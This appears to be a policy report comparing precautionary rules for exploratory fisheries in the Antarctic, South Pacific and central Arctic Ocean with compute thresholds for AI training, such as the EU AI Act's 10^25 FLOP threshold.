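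A catch that is a small share of all the krill can still be a large share of the krill in one place. If vessels took 300,000 tonnes from a strait that held three million, they would remove a tenth of the local krill, and penguins feeding chicks can't swim hundreds of kilometres to find more. CCAMLR therefore adopted a second measure, 51-07, in 2009, which divided the trigger level among the subareas, with 155,000 tonnes for the Peninsula. According to the preamble to CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-07 (2021)*, the purpose is to prevent fishing from disproportionately affecting predators, especially those that breed on land.

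Measure 51-07 was always temporary. Before an earlier renewal, the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition (ASOC), an alliance of campaign groups, warned in *Moving forward not backward with krill fishery management* (2022) that relying on Measure 51-01 alone would be irresponsible. The last version, CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-07 (2023)*, covered only the 2023/24 season.

Lin (2024) reported in *Krill* that members at the October 2024 meeting were divided between a protected area around the Peninsula and a larger krill allocation, and agreed on neither. Australia and the United States later said that one member had prevented the renewal of Measure 51-07. China replied that no delegation had asked for the measure to expire, and that it expired under its own terms. According to China, scientists had agreed on a larger catch limit, but some members insisted on linking it to the protected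 area. These accounts are compatible, because a member could end the measure simply by withholding its agreement to renew it.

In the following season, 2024/25, vessels caught krill faster than ever before. CCAMLR closed the fishery on 1 August 2025, four months before the season's end, after catches reached the trigger for the first time. The total was 624,917 tonnes, about 0.8% over the trigger. Oceanographic's *Krill or be Qrilled* attributes the excess to a reporting delay, since krill vessels report their catch only every five days.

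The larger change was in where vessels fished. They took 359,226 tonnes around the Peninsula, 57% of the total and more than twice what Measure 51-07 would have allowed there. The catch around the South Orkneys rose by 47%, while the catch around South Georgia fell by 97%. The Scientific Committee thought sea ice and the movements of krill might have contributed, but noted that the increase around the Peninsula could not have happened under the old measure. ASOC analysed ship-tracking data and found a marked increase in fishing in the Gerlache and Bransfield straits, which are rich in predators.

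The Committee concluded that the trigger level alone was not precautionary because the catch was so concentrated, and said a new distribution measure was urgently needed. China argued in the Commission that vessels naturally gather where the krill are, and that nobody had shown any ecological harm. Nobody has measured the effect. CCAMLR's figures on fishing density do not measure whether penguins or seals went hungry, and some members pointed out that CCAMLR has not defined concentration. But under a precautionary approach, managers should not wait for proof of harm, so China's argument does not answer the Committee's concern.

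The catch around the Peninsula was also about half of the 668,101 tonnes that scientists calculated as a possible limit for Subarea 48.1. They assumed that members would spread the catch among smaller units and between summer and winter, which the current rules do not require.

### Failed replacements and a second early closure

Members brought several proposals to the October 2025 meetings. They differed most in how much krill they would allow around the Peninsula:

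| Option | Limit for Subarea 48.1 (tonnes) | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Return to Measure 51-07 | 155,000 | Overall trigger stays at 620,000 tonnes |
| Updated shares from a working group | 248,000 | Overall trigger stays at 620,000 tonnes |
| British staged option | 248,000, rising to 395,000 over three years | Possible extra monitoring and closed zones |
| Norwegian proposal | 668,101 | Catch divided among five units and two seasons, with closed zones |

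The working group's shares for the four subareas add up to 806,000 tonnes, 130% of the trigger level. This gives vessels some freedom to move when ice covers one ground or krill leave another, while the trigger still caps the total catch. Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025) reports that Norway's proposal would have raised the limit for Area 48 to nearly 1.2 million tonnes.

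The British staged option comes closest to the exploratory principle, because monitoring could grow along with the catch. Norway would have allowed the larger catch first and developed the monitoring within five years. None of the four options won consensus, and neither did revised drafts from Norway and the United States at the end of the meeting. Many members would have accepted a return to Measure 51-07, but China called it outdated and ruled it out.

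Voluntary restraint did not replace the measure. Members recalled that an association of krill companies had promised to spread its catch as the lapsed rule had required, but that this had not happened. Chile said its own industry did leave Subarea 48.1 once the catch there reached 155,000 tonnes. A company that leaves early gives up krill that others can catch, so it has a reason to stay unless everyone else leaves too.

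In 2026 the fishery reached the trigger again and closed on 12 August, more than three months before the end of the season, according to *The krill crisis* (Walters, 2026). The industry presented this as proof that the system works. *Antarctic krill fishery set to close this week* (Aqua Culture Asia Pacific, 2026) reports that vessels spread their fishing over about 1,000 kilometres and took nearly 90% of their Peninsula catch after 1 April, when penguins were no longer breeding. If so, the fishery probably did less harm to penguins than the annual total suggests. But the companies chose this timing themselves, and no catch rule requires them to repeat it.

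Pressure for larger catches is growing. In *China and Norway push to increase krill harvests around Antarctica*, De Augustinis (2026) reports that both countries are adding vessels and supporting their fleets financially. The Norwegian company Aker QRILL took 52% of the Southern Ocean catch in 2025.

The Commission's October 2026 meeting ended without new krill measures or protected areas, as Heath (2026) reports in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*. Heilprin (2026) reports the same outcome in *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*, citing the conservation campaign Antarctica2030. The season that opened on 1 December 2026 is therefore the third in which vessels may take all 620,000 tonnes from one subarea.

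### Krill limits off East Antarctica

Krill vessels could also expand into East Antarctica, though they hardly fish there now. The 2024/25 krill catch across all CCAMLR waters was within a tonne of the catch in Area 48 alone. Early closures in Area 48 could encourage companies to look further east, but probably not in the same season, because sea ice is extensive there in August.

The existing limits would leave plenty of room for them. Scientists have calculated lower ones from newer surveys, and Australia has pressed the Commission to adopt them:

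| Division | Limit in force (tonnes) | Proposed limit (tonnes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58.4.1 | 440,000 | 391,754 | −11% |
| 58.4.2 | 2,645,000 | 2,088,872 | −21% |

A separate trigger level also restricts catches in Division 58.4.2. In October 2025 many members supported the new limits, while others thought scientific questions and the trigger level needed more attention. The Scientific Committee had recommended a further review of the model's inputs. The members did not agree, so the older, higher limits stayed in force. Because members disagree, a small toothfish experiment is banned in Division 58.4.1, while the krill limit there remains higher than newer science supports.

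### How the default affects bargaining

Under consensus, a proposal passes only if every member can accept it in place of the default. Suppose that one member wants to catch more krill and another wants more protection, and that they rank four outcomes in opposite order:

| Outcome | Member that wants larger catches | Member that wants more protection |
|---|---|---|
| Higher limit, no protected area | 1st | 4th |
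| 620,000 tonnes, caught anywhere | 2nd | 3rd |
| 620,000 tonnes, spread between subareas | 3rd | 2nd |
| Same spread, plus a protected area | 4th | 1st |

If the default lets vessels catch the 620,000 tonnes anywhere, every alternative is worse for one of the two members, and that member blocks it. The same happens if the default is to spread the catch. When the members' preferences are completely opposed, the default always stays in place. Actual members have more room to compromise, for example by accepting more krill fishing in return for better monitoring, but each still compares any offer with what it would get by refusing.

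In the krill fishery, the distribution measure (Measure 51-07) had an expiry date, but the trigger level did not. Members who oppose larger catches have kept the trigger at 620,000 tonnes by not agreeing to raise it. Members who wanted to spread the catch needed everyone's agreement each time the distribution measure came up for renewal. If it had been permanent, a member that disliked it would have had to offer something in return for ending it.

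China has proposed that every marine protected area have an expiry date. This would force members to review whether an area is working, but because renewal would require consensus, any one member could end the protection by refusing to renew it. A scheduled review without automatic expiry would avoid that problem.

Members also run into trouble when they leave unstated whether vessels may fish without consensus. In Division 58.4.1, they adopt an explicit ban for each season, so nobody disputes whether vessels may fish there, but Britain and Argentina still dispute this around South Georgia. Norway sided with Britain in 2025, arguing that members cannot presume a ban without explicit wording. Argentina feared that members could then fish unilaterally wherever consensus failed.

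Closing a fishery when members disagree is safer for the fish than leaving it open, but either default can reward a member for refusing every offer. One alternative is to keep the last agreed catch limit in force and lower it gradually until members agree on a new one. This would give fleets a reason to negotiate, though members who want less fishing could still gain by waiting. The limit could stop falling once it reaches the catch scientists need for research.

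For a closed exploratory fishery, the default could allow a small experiment to proceed if a large majority of scientists endorsed its design and catch limit. Anything larger would still require consensus. Every member but one recommended the experiment in Division 58.4.1, so this rule would have let vessels start comparing the gears.

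## Staged permits in the South Pacific

In the South Pacific, a permit for exploratory fishing lasts at most three years, and a fishery can stay in the exploratory stage for at most ten. These limits come from SPRFMO's *Conservation and Management Measure for the Management of New and Exploratory Fisheries* (2024), or CMM 13. SPRFMO manages high-seas fish other than tunas and similar migratory species, in waters directly north of CCAMLR's. Much of CMM 13's wording follows CCAMLR's, including the principle that a fishery should not expand faster than the information needed to manage it, but CCAMLR has no such deadlines.

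### What CMM 13 requires

CMM 13 puts new and exploratory fisheries in one category. A fishery belongs there if nobody has fished it in the previous ten years, if nobody has used the proposed type of gear in it during that time, or if the Scientific Committee has never given advice on it. Only targeted fishing that SPRFMO's Commission authorised on scientific advice counts as earlier fishing, so a company can't take a fishery out of the category by fishing it illegally.

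The ten-year test covers a fishery that reopens after decades with complete but outdated records, a case that CCAMLR's definition may miss. But CMM 13 doesn't divide the ocean into numbered areas as CCAMLR does, so it is unclear how far a fleet must move before it is in a different fishery.

A member that wants to fish sends a short description 120 days before the Scientific Committee's annual meeting, and a full Fisheries Operation Plan at least 60 days before. The plan covers much the same points as CCAMLR's, including the gear, the proposed catch and the likely effects on other species. The Scientific Committee then writes a Data Collection Plan, advises on a catch limit and states how certain its advice is.

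A compliance committee reviews the plan before the Commission decides whether to approve it. If the Commission approves the plan, it adopts a separate binding measure for that fishery, with a precautionary catch limit. Every vessel carries an independent observer, and the penalty for missing data is the same as CCAMLR's.

CMM 13 leaves out CCAMLR's requirement that the catch limit not be substantially above the catch needed to carry out the data plan. CMM 13 therefore lets the Commission base a limit on what the stock might sustain, or on what would pay for the voyage.

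### New Zealand's toothfish survey

In 2015, New Zealand proposed looking for toothfish just north of the CCAMLR boundary, where there were almost no records of fishing or surveys. *History and Progress of New Zealand’s Exploratory Fishing for Toothfish* (Fenaughty, 2026) reports that SPRFMO allowed 30 tonnes a year, or about 1,000 fish. According to SPRFMO's *CMM 14-2016 (Exploratory Toothfish Fishing)* (2016), the scientists who evaluated the plan stressed that they were not committing to extend the survey beyond 2017.

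In August 2016 the longliner San Aspiring came close to the limit after only seven sets (each a longline laid and hauled). One of its two research boxes yielded 2,300 to 2,500 kilograms per thousand hooks, and the other 70 to 100. Nearly all the fish were large adult Antarctic toothfish in poor condition, and about 85% were male. Many had recently spawned, which suggested that the stock CCAMLR manages further south also spawns north of the boundary.

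After a second voyage with similar results and little by-catch, SPRFMO approved a larger area from 2019:

| Year | Sets | Catch (tonnes) | Catch per 1,000 hooks (kg) | Toothfish tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 7 | 29.0 | 1,130 | 104 |
| 2017 | 12 | 29 | 700 | 90 |
| 2018 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 2019 | 35 | 36.5 | 290 | 114 |
| 2020 | 32 | 40.9 | 420 | 133 |
| 2021 | 33 | 24.1 | 230 | 76 |
| 2022 | 31 | 38.7 | 430 | 155 |
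| 2023 | 5 | 34.4 | 2,220 | 135 |
| 2024 | 14 | 32.6 | 950 | 122 |
| 2025 | 9 | 1.0 | 30 | 5 |

The fishery grew much more in area than in catch. It took about 266 tonnes in total, roughly 8% of what vessels caught in the Ross Sea in 2023/24 alone. Crews found no Antarctic toothfish in one of the new blocks between 2019 and 2021, and nowhere to set a line in another.

The best evidence on spawning came from fishing in different months. Fish caught in September and October 2019 had already spawned, while those caught in February and March of the next two years were developing towards it. This suggests that they spawn in the southern winter, which a larger catch in a single month would not have shown.

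Catches of similar size also produced very different amounts of information. In 2019 the crew made 35 sets across several blocks to catch 36.5 tonnes. In 2023 contaminated fuel cut the voyage short, and five sets, mostly in the best-known block, brought up 34.4 tonnes. A limit in tonnes treats the two seasons as nearly equal, although the first revealed far more about where the fish live. (Training compute is a similarly poor measure of how much developers learn from a training run.)

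The survey has not produced a separate stock estimate. Vessels had reported only 12 recaptures by 2023, too few to work out how much the fish move or where the stock ends. A crew had tagged one of the 12 in the CCAMLR area 15 years earlier, so at least some fish cross the boundary. New Zealand therefore counts its SPRFMO catches in CCAMLR's stock assessment. SPRFMO's *NZ exploratory Fishery Assessment*, a checklist for the 2024 review of New Zealand's next plan, rates this approach only "Partial" for reference points but gives the proposed catch limit a "Yes".

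In 2025 New Zealand moved to unexplored ground further west. Nine sets there caught about a tonne, mostly Patagonian toothfish. South Korea now runs an exploratory fishery that includes some of New Zealand's earlier grounds. After a decade, the New Zealand programme has expanded but is still exploratory.

### Cook Islands lobster traps

The Cook Islands received a permit in 2018 to trap lobsters and crabs along the Foundation Seamount Chain, south of Pitcairn Island. SPRFMO's *CMM 14b-2019* (2019) limited the first year to two research trips of up to 30 days each. The chain has 62 seamounts, and the Cook Islands chose to fish first at the 13 that rise to within 500 metres of the surface.

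Most of what the Cook Islands has learned about the lobster *Jasus caveorum* through its exploratory trap fishery comes from Kopernik Seamount. Traps there caught about 10 kilograms each at first, but catch rates fell as fishing continued, and the seamount was closed to fishing in March 2023. The Cook Islands' *FOP Exploratory Trap Fishery in the SPRFMO Area* (2026) gives a preliminary estimate of around 1,400 tonnes for the seamount's unfished stock, with a range of 800 to 3,120.

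The current permit, SPRFMO's *Conservation and Management Measure for Exploratory Trap Fishery* (2024), requires the Cook Islands to close Kopernik to lobster fishing if the average catch falls to 4 kilograms per trap. If catch rates follow the number of lobsters, about 40% of the unfished stock would remain at that point. The Cook Islands argue that this threshold is cautious because fisheries normally use a limit of about 20%. They chose the higher limit because the supply of young lobsters on seamounts varies so much.

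The rule is also slow to take effect, because the first check comes after 30 days. A vessel may haul 500 lobster traps a day, so at 10 kilograms per trap it could take 150 tonnes before anyone calculates the average. That would be 11% of the central estimate of the stock, or 19% of the lowest estimate. SPRFMO has since added a limit of 20 tonnes per trip, which will apply when the seamount reopens. At the original catch rate, a vessel would reach that limit in four days.

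The fishing at Kopernik ended up resembling the crab experiment at South Georgia. The Cook Islands acknowledge that they did not plan a depletion experiment, but suggest that scientists could analyse the decline as if they had. SPRFMO required a return visit in 2024 for test fishing in which the crew would keep no lobsters. SPRFMO's *Compilation of Reports from SC Intersessional Meetings* (2026) records that the test used too few traps to give a reliable catch rate. The Cook Islands agreed to ask the vessel to repeat the test. More than three years after the closure, nobody knows how far the lobsters have recovered.

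The rest of the fishery continues. It now includes a second group of seamounts east of Easter Island, and the latest of its eight trips focused on crabs. The Cook Islands have applied to keep the combined limit of 300 tonnes a year from July 2027 to June 2030, but say they need more data to assess how much they can catch. In July 2026 a working group of scientists backed the plan, subject to corrections. The Commission next meets in February 2027.

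### Objections about catches and the seabed

The Cook Islands explain that the 300-tonne limit gives the vessel flexibility to survey many grounds. They do not calculate it from the number of lobsters or crabs that scientists need to examine. They name the rock lobster fishery around Tristan da Cunha, in the South Atlantic, as the most similar one. Its limit for 2025/26 was 134.8 tonnes. The Cook Islands' limit also covers crabs and applies to a vastly larger area, but a vessel that took all 300 tonnes as lobster from a seamount like Kopernik would remove about a fifth of the stock there, so the limits on each seamount have to provide the protection.

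The European Union used a different method to set limits in its application to fish for toothfish south of Australia. Tag returns from one block gave a stock estimate of about 12,149 tonnes. The EU took the lower confidence bound, 7,270 tonnes, and asked for 3% of it, or 218 tonnes a year. For a second block, where no tags had come back, it asked for 188 tonnes, based on the area of suitable seabed. The first calculation is a cautious estimate of what the stock can sustain, but neither calculation shows how much fishing the research needs. Together, the two proposed limits are more than 13 times New Zealand's initial limit.

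A small catch spread over a large area may also provide too little information. The Cook Islands have separately proposed catching 500 tonnes a year of hapuka, a large bottom-living fish, plus up to 100 tonnes of by-catch. ECO, a New Zealand conservation group, questioned whether such scattered fishing would ever support a stock assessment, and whether depleting smaller areas might work better. The Cook Islands replied that they could judge the options after collecting data for about five years. One option is a genetic method that estimates population size from the number of close relatives among the sampled fish.

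The clearest sign of harm to the seabed came from Kopernik Valley, where traps brought up unusually large amounts of species that indicate vulnerable ecosystems. SPRFMO has banned fishing there below 250 metres. The Cook Islands estimate that their gear touches less than 1% of the area they assessed, and the vessel must move if indicator species exceed 1% of the target catch on a line.

Neither figure rules out serious local damage. Traps and corals may be concentrated on the same small summits, and a trap can crush coral without bringing any up. The Cook Islands' risk table lists the overlap between the fishery and these ecosystems as "Unknown", yet rates the remaining risk as low. The Cook Islands plan to put cameras on the traps, which would provide better evidence. They write that SPRFMO's bottom-fishing measure does not apply to traps, although their permit lists it among the measures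 that apply. The working group nevertheless advised that the plan was acceptable under that measure.

### The ten-year limit

Under CMM 13, vessels may continue after ten years of exploratory fishing only if the Commission manages the fishery as an established one. Any member can apply for that change earlier if there is enough information to meet conditions much like CCAMLR's. CCAMLR's fisheries can stay exploratory indefinitely, but a South Pacific fishery should close if it has not produced the information by the ten-year deadline.

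No fishery had made the change by September 2025, according to Australia's *Proposal to hold Toothfish workshop at SC14* (2025), and members have not settled how to count the ten years. New Zealand's first voyage was in 2016, so its ten years end in 2026 if every calendar year counts. But it has fished in only nine of those years, and in only eight on its original grounds. The Cook Islands first fished in 2019 and have reported fishing in five years since the programme began, so their limit could fall in 2029 (during the permit they have requested) or well into the 2030s. The paragraph on the limit adds to the confusion by referring members to one about replacement vessels, apparently by mistake. In July 2026 the working group was still discussing what the limit meant.

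Australia wants to bring the separate toothfish fisheries under one established regime before the deadline. It suggested using CCAMLR's decision rules where there is a stock assessment, and simpler methods based on tags or catch rates elsewhere. SPRFMO held a workshop on the exploratory toothfish fisheries on 6 September 2026. A common regime would be sensible for fish that cross permit boundaries, but it could also let poorly studied areas qualify on evidence from better-studied ones. Members that could lose a fishery will have a reason to accept weak evidence as the deadline approaches.

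Australia also raised the possibility of giving priority access to the countries that did the exploring. This would reward them for collecting data, but under CMM 13, exploratory fishing sets no precedent for how later catches are shared.

### Votes and expiring permits

SPRFMO can also adopt measures when members disagree. Under its *Convention on the Conservation and Management of High Seas Fishery Resources* (2022), members try for consensus first. If the chair considers that they have exhausted all efforts to reach it, a measure can pass with three-quarters of the votes, not counting abstentions. A member that loses the vote can object on limited legal grounds, but it must then adopt alternative measures with an equivalent effect, and a review panel examines the objection.

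A single member therefore could not keep a research plan on hold for years, the way Russia has in Division 58.4.1. But a large majority could also approve a fishery over one cautious member's objections, and the Commission has to consider the Scientific Committee's advice but does not have to follow it. The power to vote also does not guarantee a decision. SPRFMO's *14th Annual Meeting Report* (2026) records that two proposals to change the bottom-fishing rules, one to revise the boundaries and one to raise by-catch thresholds, failed for lack of consensus.

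A South Pacific member that wants to keep exploring must submit a new plan at least every three years and get it approved. If members can't agree to renew an exploratory permit, fishing stops when it expires. The lapse of the krill measure in 2024 had the opposite effect, because that measure restricted fishing.

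## The central Arctic Ocean: no commercial fishing until the science is done

Nine countries and the European Union have set the first limit on commercial fishing in the central Arctic Ocean at zero, under an agreement signed in 2018 that entered into force on 25 June 2021. *The Central Arctic Ocean fisheries moratorium* (Calderwood and Ulmer, 2023) presents the agreement as a rare case of precaution in fisheries. It relies on researchers for data before commercial fishing starts, whereas Antarctic and South Pacific rules use a small fishery to collect the data for managing a larger one.

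The parties are Canada, China, Denmark (for Greenland and the Faroe Islands), the European Union, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The ban covers the single area of high seas enclosed by the fishing zones of Canada, Greenland, Norway, Russia and the United States, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean*.

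The agreement's initial 16-year term ends in June 2037. The agreement then renews automatically for five years at a time unless a party formally objects. A party can also withdraw with six months' notice, and the others remain bound.

Automatic renewal makes the ban sturdier than CCAMLR's krill distribution measure, which lapsed when members did not agree to renew it. A party that opposes fishing can keep the ban in place until 2037 by refusing to agree to anything else, but after that a single party can end the agreement by objecting to its renewal. States would then fall back on their general duties under the law of the sea, including the cautious limits of Article 6(6) for those that have accepted the Fish Stocks Agreement.

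The agreement does not bind other countries, although the parties must take lawful steps to deter ships that undermine it. Britain asked to join in 2024, and a year later the parties were still discussing how to handle such requests.

### The order of research and fishing

The agreement treats three kinds of fishing differently:

| Activity | What must happen first |
|---|---|
| Scientific research that catches fish | No agreed measures needed, but it must not undermine the limits on other fishing |
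| Exploratory fishing, to find out whether a commercial fishery would be sustainable and feasible | The parties adopt measures for it, and the country concerned notifies the others and lets them comment |
| Commercial fishing | A regional fisheries body adopts measures to manage it, or the parties adopt interim measures of their own |

A joint research programme is meant to find out whether the area has, or will have, fish that fleets could catch sustainably, and how fishing would affect the ecosystem. The parties meet at least every two years to review the results. If the evidence supports a fishery, they can start negotiating a new regional body, and once they have agreed how to keep the stocks sustainable, they can allow some commercial fishing before that body exists. All of this requires consensus. As in Article 6(6), the text does not specify how much evidence is enough.

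The agreement has two weak points. The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC) already has authority over part of the area, so it could in principle open that part to commercial fishing under its own measures. A government could also describe a fishing trip as research, since the agreement only encourages parties to tell each other about research catches in advance.

### Unfinished rules for exploratory fishing

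The parties had until June 2024 to adopt measures for exploratory fishing. The agreement requires these measures to limit the duration, scope and scale of the fishing, and to make countries monitor it and report the results. The parties could not agree on full measures in time. According to Oceans North's *Central Arctic Ocean Fisheries Agreement Meeting Ends with Step Forward for Conservation* (2024), they instead banned exploratory fishing until full measures were in place. Oceans North, a conservation group with a delegate at the meeting, welcomed the delay.

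The parties also missed their next target, June 2025. According to Balton (2026), in *This Arctic fishing treaty has kept Russia, China, and the US working*, a working group continued the negotiations in Tokyo in February 2026, but the rules were still unfinished when the parties met in Brussels that June.

The report of the 2025 meeting, CAOFA's *Fourth Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2025), includes the working group chair's draft (CAOFA is short for the Central Arctic Ocean Fisheries Agreement). Square brackets mark much of the disputed wording:

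| Issue | Chair's draft, June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Before any exploratory fishing | [Surveys of the area that do not rely on fishing fleets, and a baseline to compare later changes with]; [a definition of vulnerable ecosystems and rules for avoiding them] |
| Review of a country's plan | The plan goes to scientists, then to the parties for [information] [comment] [approval] |
| Size of the catch | Limits on catch and effort, which the parties would set later |
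| Money | No fishing for profit |
| Length of a plan | Two years at most |
| Observers | At least one independent observer per vessel, [from another party if possible] |

In practice, what would matter most is whether the parties submit plans for "information", "comment" or "approval". If approval required consensus, one party could stop any voyage, as Russia has done in Division 58.4.1 off East Antarctica. A government that only had to inform the others could send its vessels out over the scientists' objections. The agreement itself requires only notice and a chance to comment.

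Unlike CCAMLR's Measure 21-02, the draft doesn't tie the catch limit to the catch that the research needs, because it has no formula for the limit. The ban on profit partly makes up for this, because a company that can't profit from extra fish has little reason to ask for them. But the company also has little reason to make the voyage, so governments would probably have to pay for it, which would remove much of the financial advantage of using fishing crews to collect data.

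The parties also disagree about whether sea-ice habitats count as vulnerable ecosystems. Their scientists recommended starting the list with corals, sponges, hydrothermal vents and underwater mountains. China argued that sea-ice habitats should not count, since no other regional body had classed them this way. Indigenous representatives replied that marine mammals breathe, breed and give birth along the ice. The Inuit Circumpolar Council (2026), which takes part through three national delegations, pressed in Tokyo for stronger rules on avoiding sea ice. If the parties keep the bracketed condition in the draft, a dispute over what counts as a vulnerable ecosystem could hold up all exploratory fishing.

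### Slow progress in the joint research

The parties' scientists agreed on a detailed research plan in April 2024. The working group responsible for mapping and monitoring told CAOFA that it had done very little over the following year. It was supposed to finish four documents on standard methods, but it found a leader for only one of the writing teams and completed none. Nobody volunteered to be its second co-chair. In March 2025 the scientists decided to concentrate on two methods, echo sounders and trawl nets. Different countries' surveys are hard to combine without common methods, and CCAMLR's members have a similar worry about mixing longline designs.

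Three months later, the governments noted "very extensive progress" in carrying out the programme. That is hard to reconcile with the working group's report, or with the governments' remark at the same meeting that little to no mapping and monitoring of the ecosystem was taking place. China's delegation had pointed out in March that nobody had systematic or quantitative surveys of the area's fish. So by mid-2025 researchers still didn't know whether there are stocks worth fishing, which was the main question the programme was meant to settle.

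Scientists have learned more about other parts of the ecosystem. National expeditions, including a Chinese one around the Chukchi shelf north of the Bering Strait, have collected data. In *Central Arctic Ocean Fisheries Agreement*, Müller describes attending a symposium in Brussels in June 2026 to present new work on how sea ice supports marine life.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has disrupted these meetings less than other Arctic diplomacy. The Arctic Council, the main forum for cooperation in the region, greatly reduced its work after the invasion. But Balton reports that Russian experts have taken part in every meeting of the parties since 2022. By contrast, *The Teetering State of Norwegian-Russian Management Cooperation of Northeast Arctic Cod Stocks* (Brown, 2026) describes growing political pressure on Norway and Russia's joint management of a valuable existing fishery.

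Four Russian scientists joined the scientific group's online meeting in November 2024, but attending a meeting doesn't mean they are doing research with the other members. The participant list places none of them in either of the group's technical working groups. Politics may not be the reason, since the list has nobody from the Danish delegation in them either. The group's scientists blamed their slow progress on a shortage of people and resources, which depend on what each government chooses to contribute.

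### A cheap ban before there was an industry

The parties were able to agree largely because they had almost nothing to give up. Ice had covered the area all year until recently, and nobody had ever fished there commercially. The preamble records the parties' belief that commercial fishing was unlikely to become viable in the near future.

Balton, who chaired the negotiations for the United States, adds that each side gained something. The United States limited foreign fishing activity north of Alaska, while China, Japan and South Korea won recognition as participants in Arctic affairs. The agreement also left open the possibility of fishing later. The five countries with coasts on the central Arctic Ocean first settled their position in a 2015 declaration, then brought in Iceland and the parties with large distant-water fleets.

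Several of these countries had already agreed to a ban that came too late to save a fishery. Fleets overfished pollock in the "Donut Hole", a pocket of high seas in the Bering Sea, until the stock collapsed. By 1994, China, Japan, Poland, Russia, South Korea and the United States had agreed to stop fishing there until they understood the stock better.

Balton thinks the Arctic agreement may be the best example of the precautionary approach in international law. A sceptic can reply that it proves little, because governments gave up a fishery they did not have and did not expect to have soon. If a government saw one chance in twenty that its fleet could earn $20 million a year in the central Arctic before 2037, the ban would cost it about $1 million a year on average. A country whose krill vessels already earn $20 million a year would lose all of it under a similar ban, and would have to justify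 the loss to the vessels' owners and crews.

The sceptic is right that the agreement does not show what states will do when restraint is expensive. Even with so little at stake, the parties missed their own three-year deadline for agreeing on exploratory fishing. Shipping is also growing in the region, and companies may start mining the seabed. The Belfer Center's *Sustainable Arctic Ocean Management* reports a workshop's view that the precaution applied to fishing must now extend to these industries, which suggests that the fishing ban has not been easy to copy.

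But the low cost is also the best argument for acting early. Without a ban, a company that expected the ice to retreat could have built trawlers for the area and started fishing before anyone set a limit. Its government would then have had jobs and investments to defend in any negotiation. The ban gives companies little reason to build such ships, so governments are less likely to have those interests to defend. (In AI, this argument would apply most clearly to a new paradigm that no company yet depends on.) The ban will be seriously tested if commercially valuable fish appear in the area, or when the parties decide whether to let the agreement renew in 2037.

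### Learning without a fishery

No fishing companies are there to supply data, so the Arctic approach works only if governments pay for surveys. A government that wants a fishery has some reason to fund research, but one that prefers the ban can leave the work undone. Still, slow research does not harm the fish, and unlike the toothfish grounds in Division 58.4.1, the area has no series of catch records to interrupt.

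The parties' experts disagree about how much surveys can do. Dr Glubokov, a Russian scientist, stressed to the scientific group that exploratory fishing can supply basic data for later decisions. Oceans North argues that less disruptive methods provide accurate and comprehensive data without the by-catch and habitat damage that fishing causes. Both are partly right, because the two approaches suit different questions.

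Surveys are the better way to find out what lives in an area before anyone disturbs it. An echo sounder sends a pulse of sound into the water, and analysts estimate the number of fish from the strength of the echo. They need to know how long the fish are, because a fish half as long typically returns about a quarter of the echo. So 1,000 fish 20 centimetres long return about the same echo as 4,000 fish 10 centimetres long, which would weigh only about half as much in total. A few net hauls can show how long the fish are, so even surveyors usually have to catch some.

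An unfished stock also lets scientists measure how quickly fish die naturally. If each age group is about 88% as numerous as the one a year younger, and a similar number of young fish arrive every year, the natural death rate is about 0.13 a year. Once a fleet arrives, analysts have to separate these deaths from those caused by fishing. In the Ross Sea, they now have to assume a natural death rate. A small fishery that starts too early can therefore spoil information that scientists can't collect later.

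Surveys are much less useful for predicting how a stock will respond to fishing. They can't show whether enough young fish will survive once there are fewer adults, and they reveal little about the by-catch of commercial gear or whether vessels could cover their costs. Tagging also works poorly in surveys. If 500 tagged fish were alive in a stock of 78,000 tonnes, about the size of the Ross Sea's original spawning stock, a survey that caught five tonnes would have about a 3% chance of finding even one tag.

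A ban and a small catch limit therefore work best in sequence, with the ban first, as the bracketed conditions in the chair's draft would require. Surveys would show whether there are enough fish to justify further study, and a small fishery could then test how they respond to fishing.

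## Existing rules and proposals that restrict AI training by scale or capability

In late 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States limits how much compute a developer may use to train a model. EU and Californian law set thresholds in FLOP, but a developer that crosses one only takes on extra duties, such as testing the model or publishing a safety plan. By contrast, a toothfish vessel that reaches its catch limit has to stop fishing. Some AI companies have promised to restrict their own AI development under certain conditions, and researchers have drafted treaties that would cap training.

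These instruments can be compared with CCAMLR's exploratory fishery rule on five features. Under that rule, members give notice before they fish, the catch stays under a cap, vessels must supply data, scientists from other countries review the plans, and the fishery may grow only when the evidence supports it.

The thresholds below run from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP, and each increase of one in the exponent means ten times as much computation. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, would take about 320 years at its full rated speed to perform 10^25 FLOP, so developers use thousands of chips at once.

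### The European Union's 10^25 threshold

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities. The law therefore uses compute as a convenient first test for capability, which is its main concern.

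Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Recital 112 notes that developers plan training and allocate compute in advance, so they will often know before the run ends and sometimes before it starts. But they don't have to wait for a reply before training. If a company decides the size of a 100-day run on the first day and gives notice two weeks later, the run is 14% complete by then. CCAMLR's June deadline, by contrast, gives scientists months to review a plan before the season opens.

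A developer can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it has to prove this or the model stays in the stricter class. When the Commission has designated a model on its own initiative, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has detailed new reasons. The Act therefore has a procedure for leaving the stricter class, while CCAMLR still has no such procedure for the Ross Sea. However, the Act's procedure only changes which duties apply, not whether the developer may train a larger model.

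Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it behave dangerously). Under Recital 114, this should happen especially before the model first goes on the market, and company staff or outsiders may do the testing. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

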